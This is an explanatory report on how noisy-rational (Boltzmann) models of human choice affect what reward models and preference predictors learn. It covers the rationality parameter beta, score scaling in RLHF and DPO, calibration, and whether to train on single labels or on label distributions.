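# How models of noisy human choice shape what preference models learn

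## What is a noisy-rational choice, and what do preference models learn from it?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices. Robot designers use it to adapt a robot's behavior to its owner, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. The data are usually comparisons in which a person picks one of two options.

People do not always give the same answer to the same comparison. Suppose someone watches two recordings of a robot laying a table. The robot shuts the cupboards as it goes in recording A and leaves them open in recording B. The viewer likes a tidy kitchen and picks A. A researcher shows them the same two recordings on nine later days, and across all ten viewings they pick A seven times and B three times. Their taste may well have stayed the same throughout. Perhaps their attention wandered on some days, or the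 cupboards hardly seemed to matter.

A learning system that treated every answer as exact could not fit this record, because no fixed ranking puts A above B and also B above A. Most systems therefore assume that people make noisy-rational choices. A noisy-rational person picks the better option more often than the worse one, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is large.

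### The rule

To turn this into a formula, give each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The usual rule makes an option's probability rise exponentially with its utility:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / (sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options)

This is the softmax rule, and people who choose by it are also called Boltzmann-rational, after a physics formula with the same form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how consistent the choices are. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows towards infinity, the choices become less noisy and the chance of picking the best option approaches 1.

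If three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the person picks the options with probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

With only two options the rule gets simpler. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × utility of A), and what remains is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Here is what that gives when A is better by exactly 1:

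| β | P(A over B) at a gap of 1 | How often the person picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | about 38 times in 100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | about 27 times in 100 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about once in 22,000 |

The size of the gap matters as much as β because the formula contains only their product. With β fixed at 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.525, close to a coin toss, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. The viewer who picked A on seven days out of ten fits a product of about 0.85, but we can't tell from the tally alone whether this is a careful person who barely minds about cupboards or a careless one who minds a good deal.

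### Where the rule comes from

Many other curves also start at one half, rise with the gap and level off near 1. Researchers have offered several arguments for using this one, each based on different assumptions.

The oldest of the general ones was published by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates it with two assumptions. The first, positivity, is that each option in any pair has some chance of winning. The second, Luce's choice axiom, is that the chance of picking A from a large set equals the chance that the pick falls in a smaller set within it that contains A, times the chance of picking A from that smaller set alone. This means that the odds of A against B don't depend on which other options are available. The three-option example obeys the axiom. The pick falls on one of the top two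 options with probability 0.910, the best option beats the second in a straight pair with probability 0.731, and 0.910 × 0.731 is 0.665, the figure above.

Luce proved from these two assumptions that the choice probabilities must have the exponential form for some set of numbers, one per option. Those numbers are derived from the choices, and nothing in the theorem makes them equal to a utility measured or assumed beforehand. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, links them to such a utility with a stronger assumption, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. The odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, while the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. So the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products,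 and among increasing functions only the exponential does that. Pitis points out that the argument needs a third option, because with only two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the assumption.

Luce's axiom causes problems when some of the options are near-copies of each other. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule assigns the paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the one different response about 9%, because it counts each paraphrase as a separate candidate.

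The Bradley–Terry model, presented in 1952, covers only comparisons between two items. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as exp(β × utility) gives the two-option rule. This is a modelling choice more than a derivation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the choice assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number per option determines them, that only the difference between the numbers matters, that comparisons are independent of each other, and that who is answering has no effect. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the model only as a local approximation that yields a simple loss.

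A third argument places the noise in how the person values the options. At the moment of choice, the person feels each option's utility plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the larger total. Suppose the disturbances are independent across options and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the two-option rule. The choice of a Gumbel distribution looks arbitrary, since one could instead assume a normal distribution, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone did in 1927.

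Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, examined how much the shape of the noise affects predicted choices. It matters little when people choose between two options. Luce had already shown in a table that normal noise and the choice axiom make almost identical predictions for pairs, and Yellott proved that some less familiar noise shapes match the axiom exactly. When people also choose among three options, only Gumbel noise matches it. Yellott also found a more intuitive reason for the Gumbel shape. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same when there are instead several identical servings of each drink, in equal numbers. Among models that add noise to utility, only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

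Papers also differ on whether the randomness belongs to individuals or to a population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds the Gumbel disturbance to the utility of each annotator, a person paid to label the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) spreads it over a population and defines the choice probability as the chance that a randomly drawn member picks the option. The formula is the same, but β has a different meaning in the population version. If 73 people out of 100 always pick A and the other 27 always pick B, a fitted β × gap of 1 measures how much the group agrees, not how careful each person was.

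The last argument comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of hunting for the best. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available utility by a fixed average amount, ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out pattern that still fits, to avoid further assumptions about the person. This gives the softmax rule, with β determined by ε. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. For two options whose utilities differ by 1, the average shortfall equals the probability of picking the worse option, so a shortfall of 0.269 gives β = 1 and one of 0.378 gives β = 0.5.

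But in a pair, fixing the average already fixes the probabilities, so the entropy principle adds nothing. The argument also treats only one set of options at a time. If the same person falls short by 0.269 on a pair with a gap of 10, the matching β is about 0.36, not 1. Nearly all the models that use the rule make the extra assumption that a person has the same β across easy and hard questions.

So the three arguments single out the exponential only when there are at least three options, while most preference data come in pairs. For pairs, the logistic curve is a convention. Yellott's comparison with normal noise suggests that this convention is fairly harmless, as long as each option has one utility and errors depend only on the difference in utility. There is good evidence that people often do not err in that way.

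### The scale of β, and its other names

None of these derivations supplies a value for β, and choice data alone can't determine one, because multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. Pitis therefore calls talk of the right value "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". A β of 1 in two papers describes equally noisy people only if both papers measure utility in the same units. Many papers on language models leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the size of the learned scores account for the noise level.

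The names for β can also be confusing. In physics, β is the inverse of temperature, and a high temperature means more disorder. Some papers follow physics and use a temperature or noise scale equal to 1/β. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, for example, uses a Gumbel scale τ (tau), where a higher τ means more noise. Others call β itself a temperature. Pitis's paper uses both terms, "inverse temperature" in one passage and "temperature" for a β in another. Work on fine-tuning language models also often uses β for the weight of a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, and in Pitis's notation that weight is 1/β. The safe way to interpret the parameter is to check whether raising it makes choices more or less consistent.

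### Two kinds of model

Two quite different kinds of model learn from noisy choices, and the noise enters them at different places.

A score model gives each option a number. The best-known example is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a chatbot towards responses that people preferred. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that account for their picks. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) express the model's predicted probability of a pick using the two-option rule, replacing the utility gap with the difference between the two responses' learned scores. They note that developers usually hold β constant.

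A preference predictor instead takes a set of answers from one person and outputs that person's likely preferences. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, built one for a simulated household robot that sets a table. Its input is ten comparisons, each made up of two robot runs and the user's pick. It predicts the state in which the user wants the robot to leave the cupboards and other receptacles, how many of them it should operate, and in what order it should do the sub-tasks. The users were simulated too, so the researchers knew every user's true preference and could add noise to the picks at will. They generated about 2.6 million examples, using β values of 10, 1 and 0.5 as well as picks with no noise.

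Here is one made-up training example for each kind of model:

| | Score model | Preference predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A question about descaling a kettle, with response A (vinegar) and response B (citric acid) | Ten pairs of robot runs, with one user's picks: A, B, B, A and so on |
| Label | The annotator picked A | Leave cupboards closed; open as few as possible; snacks before dishes |
| Output after training | A score for any response | The likely preferences of a new user |
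| Where a slip ends up | In the label | In the input, and sometimes in the label as well |

If an annotator prefers response B but clicks on A by mistake, the result is a label flip, a recorded choice that reverses the person's preference. The score model cannot distinguish this from a real preference for A, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Only other comparisons can reverse that change. With many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted shares of choices match the recorded shares, including slips, as closely as the model allows. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions.

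In the preference predictor, a slip among the ten picks leaves the label correct. The user still likes closed cupboards, but one pick suggests otherwise. The predictor can learn from many such examples how much to trust each pick. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, one valuing A above B by 1 and the other valuing B above A by 1. If β is 1, Bayes' rule gives a 73.1% chance that a user who picks A once is of the first kind. A second pick of A raises the chance to 88.1%, while a pick of B returns it to 50%. If β is 10, the first pick of A alone gives 99.995%. If users never slip, each answer becomes a hard constraint, as Jeon and colleagues show, so one pick rules out the other kind of user entirely.

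Unlike this report, papers on reward learning often use "preference predictor" to mean the Bradley–Terry formula itself, which turns two scores into a probability. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the term this way. In this report's terms, the model in that paper is a score model.

### Targets and losses

A training label, or target, can take two forms. A single target names one outcome, such as "this annotator picked A" or "this user wants the cupboards closed." A distribution target, also called a soft label, assigns a probability to every outcome, such as 0.731 to A and 0.269 to B.

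The model's output is also a set of probabilities, and the loss measures how badly they fit the target. For a single target, the standard measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.223, when the annotator picks A, and −ln(0.2), or 1.609, when the annotator picks B. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls log loss, applied to the Bradley–Terry formula, the default objective for reward models trained on pairs.

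Cross-entropy extends log loss to distribution targets by averaging the log loss for each outcome, weighted by the target's probabilities. With the target above, the same model scores 0.731 × 0.223 + 0.269 × 1.609, which is about 0.596. A model that gave A exactly 0.731 would score 0.582, the lowest value possible for this target. A model that gave A 0.99995 would score 2.69, because its log loss would be very large in the 27% of cases in which B wins. Log loss is the special case of cross-entropy in which the target puts all its probability on one outcome.

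A thousand single labels, 731 for A and 269 for B, give the same average loss as one distribution target with those shares. Training a score model on enough single choices therefore trains it toward the distribution, though the two kinds of target can give different results when data are scarce.

Narcomey and colleagues tried both forms for their preference predictor. The single-target version used cross-entropy against the user's one true preference. For the other version, they grouped examples with the same ten comparisons and the same ten picks, and used the share of each preference in the group as the target. If four examples matched, and three users wanted the cupboards closed while one had no preference, the target would be 0.75 for closed and 0.25 for no preference. They trained on these targets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the lowest value it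 could take for that target. The subtracted part does not depend on the model, so for the same target both measures push the model in the same direction.

The 0.75 for closed cupboards describes ambiguity, because users with different tastes can give the same ten answers even if none of them ever slips. A score model's soft label of 0.731 for a pair of responses instead describes how often people choose one over the other, so it includes the noise in their choices. Narcomey and colleagues also built a third set of targets by matching examples on their noisy picks instead of the noise-free ones. These targets mix ambiguity with noise, so a user's slips reach the preference predictor through the label as well as the input.

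## What does a learned score still predict when people's noise level changes?

A company might train a score model on the choices of careful annotators and then use it to predict what hurried customers will pick. If the two groups value everything alike and differ only in β, the model can still rank the options correctly for the customers, but its predicted probabilities will be wrong. They can be less accurate than predicting 50% for each option in a pair.

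### Scores are utilities stretched by β

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that with unlimited data, a score model's average log loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice shares for each pair. Each pair is weighted by how often the data compare it. If some set of scores fits every share exactly, the best-fitting scores reduce this divergence to zero and therefore reproduce the training group's choice probabilities on practically every pair the data cover.

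That result is about probabilities, and utility appears nowhere in it. To bring utility in, compare the log-odds, the logarithm of P(A over B) divided by P(B over A). For a noisy-rational person the log-odds are β times the utility gap. For the model they are the difference between the two scores. When the probabilities match, so do the log-odds:

score of A − score of B = training β × utility gap

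*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of the noise at 1. The learned scores therefore absorb the annotators' noise level. A pair with an underlying gap of 1 ends up 10 points apart if the annotators had a β of 10, but 1 point apart if they had a β of 1. The scores alone don't show whether a large difference comes from a large underlying gap or a high β.

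Researchers who study how travellers choose routes have the same problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that work, notes that the weights on travel time and cost give a value of time only after the analyst fixes a scale.

The scale of learned scores need not come from a person. Suppose a developer draws each "preferred" response from a good text generator and each "rejected" one, independently, from a bad generator. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. A response that makes up 30% of the good generator's output and 10% of the bad one's gets ln 3, or about 1.1. The spread of these scores depends on how much the two generators differ, not on how consistently anyone chooses.

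### The ranking carries over

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So if the softmax rule is right and there is enough data, the learned scores rank options in the same order as the utilities, and this ranking holds for people with any β above zero. Careless people still pick the higher-scoring option more often, but by a smaller margin than careful people do.

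How much data is enough depends on β. Suppose a researcher uses the majority of repeated picks to infer which of two options a person prefers, and the gap between the options is 1. At β = 10, a single pick is right 99.995% of the time. At β = 1, the researcher needs 11 picks to be right 95% of the time, and at β = 0.1, about 1,080.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) ran experiments that kept the neural network and training procedure fixed, varied the noise in the comparisons, and tested on clean data. Noisier comparisons gave higher regret, meaning that decisions based on the learned scores fell further short of the best ones. This happened with both the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve.

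*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used much more data. Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of its 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels once there are enough comparisons. This would be expected if random errors slow the learning of a ranking without biasing it towards a different one.

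### The probabilities do not

Take one pair with a gap of 1, and suppose training has found the exact score difference.

| Trained at | Tested at | Predicted share of A | Actual share of A | Log loss | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | β = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.731 | 2.69 | 0.58 |
| β = 1 | β = 10 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |

A model that gave every option a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. The model in the first row ranks the pair correctly, but its loss is almost four times as high. The model in the second row also has a loss far above the best possible, but it is well below 0.69.

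The two directions differ because log loss has no upper limit. For the first model, 27 of every 100 picks go to B, and the loss on each is about 10, the size of the score difference. If the training group's β had been 100, the average loss would have been 26.9. In the second row, nearly every pick is A, and the loss on each is −ln(0.731), or 0.31. A model that scores A above B gives A a probability of at least 0.5, however small the score difference, so the loss on a pick of A can't exceed 0.69.

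Calibration error, another common measure, does not capture this difference. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that options it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. In both rows of the table, the predicted and actual shares differ by 0.269. A calibration error of that size could come from overconfident or underconfident scores, but overconfident scores raise the log loss much more.

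Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a model to find the best of four responses. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the softmax rule and compared these with how often the top choice was correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Accuracy and calibration need not go together, since multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would leave its accuracy unchanged but alter its calibration. The frequencies in this test come from the benchmark's own correct answers, so a model that matches them may still be badly calibrated to the choices of a group of hurried customers.

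### Repairing the scale

Multiplying every score by (test β)/(training β) corrects the predictions in both rows of the table. In the first row, multiplying the score difference of 10 by 1/10 gives 1, and the model predicts 0.731. In the second, multiplying the difference of 1 by 10 gives 10, and the model predicts 0.99995. Both losses drop to their lowest possible values.

Only the ratio of the two βs matters, and a modest set of choices from the new group is enough to estimate it. If the new people pick A 73.1% of the time, their log-odds are 1, and dividing by the learned difference of 10 gives a multiplier of 0.1. With many pairs, one picks the multiplier that gives the lowest log loss. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does something similar. It freezes the learned scores, then re-estimates their scale and a rate of label flips on comparisons held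 back from training.

Rescaling the scores by a single number works only if the original scores are accurate. At β = 10 and a gap of 1, people pick the worse option only about once in 22,000 choices, so it is hard to distinguish a score difference of 10 from one of 12 with a few thousand comparisons of that pair alone. Everyone's β must also change by the same factor. Suppose a model trained at β = 1 is used to predict the choices of a new group, in which half the people have a β of 10 and half have a β of 1. Score differences would have to be multiplied by 1.86 for pairs with a gap of 1 but by 1.24 for pairs with a gap of 3, so no single multiplier fits both, although the ranking is still right.

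A multiplier fails in the same way when choices follow a curve of a different shape. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, simulated people whose choice probabilities were the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. With no shift, this is the softmax rule. At the largest shift, the formula gives A a probability of 0.56 at a gap of 1 and 0.94 at a gap of 2. A model that assumes the logistic curve would infer score differences of 0.24 and 2.76 from these probabilities. The order is right, but the second difference is more than eleven times the first, while the true gap is only twice as large.

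Kallus then trained policies on such choices. A policy, such as a chatbot, is a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and assumes the logistic curve. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell steadily, while a method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. DPO showed a similar pattern in a small trial with a language model, where a reward model stood in for the people.

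*Sign-SZPO* (2025) compared reinforcement learning methods that assumed a logistic curve when the true one was a straight line. Most got significantly worse. One still learned sensible behavior, because it recovered the sign of each difference in value and got only the size wrong.

### What the scale does to a trained policy

Chatbot developers mostly use scores to train a policy, and the scale of the scores matters there even if nobody looks at a predicted probability. RLHF rewards the policy according to the score of each response and penalizes it for moving away from the policy it started with. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

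*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the best policy under this arrangement. At the optimum, the score minus the penalty weight times log(new probability / starting probability) must be equal for all responses. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from one response to another would bring a gain. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / penalty weight)

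where ∝ means "proportional to". Only the ratio of score to penalty weight appears. Halving β in the labels halves every score difference, and this has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty weight.

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving response A 20% of the time and response B 80%. A is better by 1, and the penalty weight is 1.

| β of the annotators | Score difference | Final share of A | Penalty weight with the same effect at β = 1 |
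|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 65% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.98% | 0.1 |

The users' tastes are the same in every row, but the chatbot produces B most of the time in the first row and almost never in the last. This difference comes entirely from how consistent the annotators were.

A large scale also enlarges mistakes in the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the pull towards high scores is strong, even a small score gap between two responses can shift a lot of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model can have large effects on the trained policy. An error of 0.1 in a score difference changes the odds between two responses by about 11% when the penalty weight is 1, and more than sevenfold when it is 0.05.

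A developer can avoid this problem by fixing how far the policy may move instead of fixing the penalty weight. Kallus shows that the policy then no longer depends on the scale of the scores. After training, the method searches for the penalty weight that brings the policy to the permitted divergence on a sample of prompts, which requires no preference labels. If noisier annotators halve all the scores, the search halves the penalty weight and arrives at the same policy. A developer who only generates several responses and shows the one with the highest score can ignore the scale, because that choice depends only on the ranking.

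Neither kind of penalty setting helps when the noise varies by topic, because a single penalty weight cannot even out the differences between topics. Suppose annotators have a β of 2 on cooking questions and 1 on tax questions, perhaps because tax questions are harder to judge. With the numbers above, the better response rises from 20% to 65% on cooking questions but only to 40% on tax questions.

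In DPO, the noise level is part of a coefficient that most papers also call β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this coefficient is the penalty weight divided by the annotators' noise scale or, in the terms used here, the penalty weight times the rationality parameter. The comparisons cannot separate these two factors. In theory, a smaller coefficient should let the policy move further from its starting point.

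Kruzhilov's training runs did not follow that pattern. They used a four-billion-parameter language model, plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, and the policy hardly moved at very small coefficients. The divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at a coefficient of 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at 0.01. The coefficient also multiplies the size of every training update, so a very small coefficient leaves the model near its starting point when training ends. The equivalence between noisier labels and a heavier penalty therefore describes the best policy, which a real run may not reach.

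DPO's loss can hide such differences because it depends only on the coefficient multiplied by how far the policy has moved the two responses' probabilities apart. Kruzhilov compared two runs with nearly identical validation losses. One had moved about three times as far from the starting policy as the other, and their win rates on a chatbot benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by the coefficient distinguishes such runs without changing the optimum.

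### Noisy test labels hide true accuracy

Developers often judge a score model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the person picked the higher-scored option. Accuracy depends on the test group's β even when the model's ranking is perfect, because people with a lower β pick the lower-ranked option more often. On pairs with a gap of 1, a model with a perfect ranking correctly predicts 99.995% of choices by people with a β of 10, but only 73.1% of choices by people with a β of 1.

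Call the model's true accuracy the share of pairs in which it favors the option the person really prefers. Suppose each test label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. The model gets credit in two cases: it is right and the label is intact, or it is wrong and the label has flipped as well. Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × true accuracy + ε × (1 − true accuracy) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

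With ε = 0.25, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. Differences between models shrink too, so models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 70% and 65%. If each model has its own test pairs, telling these two apart takes about seven times as many pairs as with clean labels.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* applies the same algebra to the probability of a recorded label, and notes that data can identify the flip rate ε only when it is below one half. Labels that flip 60% of the time look exactly like labels that come from people with the opposite tastes and flip 40% of the time.

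One can run the formula backwards to estimate true accuracy, but only if flips are as likely on the pairs the model gets wrong as on the pairs it gets right. Noisy-rational people don't slip that evenly. At β = 1 they pick the worse option 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and 5% of the time when it is 3. A test set with equal numbers of these close and clear pairs has an average flip rate of 25%, as before. Here is how three models would do on it:

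| Right on close pairs | Right on clear pairs | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 66% | 70% |
| 70% | 100% | 85% | 73.5% | 67.5% |

Real score models probably resemble the first and third rows more than the second, because a small error in the scores can reverse a close pair. In such models, the mistakes and the flipped labels fall on the same pairs and often cancel out. The formula would correct the first model's 74% to 98%, but its true accuracy is 90%.

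The test also ranks the third model above the second, although the third model's true accuracy is lower. That order is arguably better here. A mistake on a close pair lowers the person's utility by 0.2 and a mistake on a clear pair lowers it by 3, so the second model's errors do far more harm.

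## Is it better to train on single choices or on the distribution of choices?

Suppose ten people judge the same pair of responses, and seven pick A. A developer can train a score model on the shares, 0.7 and 0.3, or on single choices. If each single choice is a fresh draw from the shares, both methods give the same loss on average and push the model in the same average direction. Published comparisons often seem to disagree because they use a different kind of "single label", such as one choice reused throughout training or the winner of a majority vote.

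### Fresh draws have the same average loss

Let p be the share of people who choose A, and q the probability the model gives to A. With the distribution as the target, the loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

When the target is a single choice, the loss is −ln q if the person picks A (probability p) and −ln(1 − q) if the person picks B (probability 1 − p). The expected loss is the expression above.

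The gradients agree too. Let z be the difference between the two scores, so that q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to z is q − 1 after a pick of A and q after a pick of B. The average slope is

p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p

which is also the slope for the distribution target. Either way, the average push on the model disappears when q equals p.

Sampling single choices adds variance to the slope. The two possible slopes, q − 1 and q, are always 1 apart, so their variance is p(1 − p) regardless of the model's current prediction, q. For example, if p = 0.731 and q = 0.8, the distribution target gives a slope of 0.069 every time. Single choices give −0.2 about 73% of the time and 0.8 the rest of the time. These slopes also average 0.069, but their standard deviation is 0.44, more than six times the average. Averaging over about 41 such comparisons reduces the standard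 deviation to the size of the average.

The variance of a single choice is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly. At β = 1, it falls to 0.045 for a utility gap of 3. At β = 10, it is only 0.00005 for a gap of 1, so when people are very consistent, it hardly matters whether a developer trains on single choices or on the distribution.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the same result for any number of options. They also found that in a real network, the more annotators disagreed about an example, the more the last layer's gradients varied, with an average rank correlation of 0.94.

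### Resampled, reused and majority labels

The proof assumes that a new label is drawn each time an example comes up. A developer who knows the vote shares can do this by drawing a new label for every pair at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data). We call these resampled labels.

Most preference datasets don't allow training on the distribution of choices because they hold only one choice per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four annotations for each comparison but kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Even if people choose A 73.1% of the time, the target for that pair is then 1 or 0 in every epoch, and a large network can memorize it even if the annotator made a mistake. The equal-loss result still holds on average over all the datasets the developer might have collected, but the developer trains on only one of them.

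How much this matters depends on the number of epochs. In the first epoch, a reused label is no different from a resampled one because the model has not yet trained on it. The proof therefore applies in full to a score model trained for one epoch on one choice per pair.

A majority label changes the target itself. Here is what happens to a pair with a gap of 1 when people have a β of 1:

| Votes per pair | How often the majority picks A | Score difference that fits |
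|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 82.2% | 1.53 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 1.95 |
| 11 | 95.2% | 2.99 |

Training on the majority choice has much the same effect as using annotators with a higher β. The ranking stays correct, but the scores spread out and the predicted probabilities are too extreme for any individual person. A majority of three turns a score difference of 1 into 1.53 and a difference of 3 into 5.02, so no single multiplier exactly undoes the spreading.

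### An experiment with images

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these labels on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories such as cat and truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 80% of the images for 200 epochs. They then measured its log loss on the remaining images against the full distribution of human votes.

In one set of runs they limited how many votes per image the network could learn from. They compared distribution targets with resampled labels and with a method that goes through an image's votes in a fixed order, one per epoch. Each figure is the average log loss of five runs:

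| Votes per image | Distribution target | Resampled label | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

The single votes did better in every row, which the equal-loss result does not predict. A likely reason is that shares based on a few votes are unreliable. If 90% of people would call an image a cat, five voters will all say "cat" 59% of the time, and the distribution target then puts the probability of "cat" at 100%. Training on single votes may keep the network from fitting such chance errors too closely. The advantage of single votes tended to be larger on images where the few votes misrepresented the full distribution, but the correlation was weak, between 0.05 and 0.16.

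The benefit of training on single votes does not seem to come from randomness, because taking the votes in a fixed order worked as well as drawing them at random. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that networks trained on single votes ended up in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, but they do not show that this causes the better predictions.

The advantage disappeared when the network could learn from all the votes. These are averages over ten runs:

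| Label | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled each epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Distribution target | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |

The first two methods differ from each other by much less than repeated runs of the same method do. Training on the majority label lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point but raised log loss by more than 40%, as expected, because the majority label keeps the ranking but exaggerates the probabilities.

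Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried keeping each sampled label for several epochs before drawing a new one. The log loss rose from 0.503 with a new label every epoch to 0.546 when labels were kept for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. Over 200 epochs, keeping labels for 50 epochs gives each image only four draws. They did not test a single draw for the whole run, which is what most preference data provide.

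The results for small numbers of votes are suggestive at best. With five runs per setting, none of the twelve differences could have been statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, even if all five runs had differed in the same direction. Distribution targets also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests how much these averages vary by chance.

These results also come from image labels, so applying them to preferences is an inference. The algebra carries over directly, but the effects may differ in size. Reusing labels should harm a score model trained for one or two passes through its data much less than a network trained for 200.

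### The case for distribution targets

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of some true label. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen text and image models, with ten runs per setting:

| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, distribution | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, distribution |
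|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of a text | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Hard images from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the annotators' distribution fell by 13%, 16% and 32%. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that matches only the result for images, and the three reductions average about 20%. On the sentence task, the classifier's uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.13 to 0.28.

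This is good evidence against majority labels, but it does not show that single votes are worse than distributions, because Singh and colleagues did not train on single votes. Their result fits the image experiment, where majority labels did badly and resampled votes did as well as the full distribution.

Which training target does better can also depend on the measure. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the single labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it. Training on these labels gave the highest F1 score, which measures how well yes-or-no predictions match the labels. Training on distributions gave a lower loss when predictions were compared with the share of annotators who chose each emotion.

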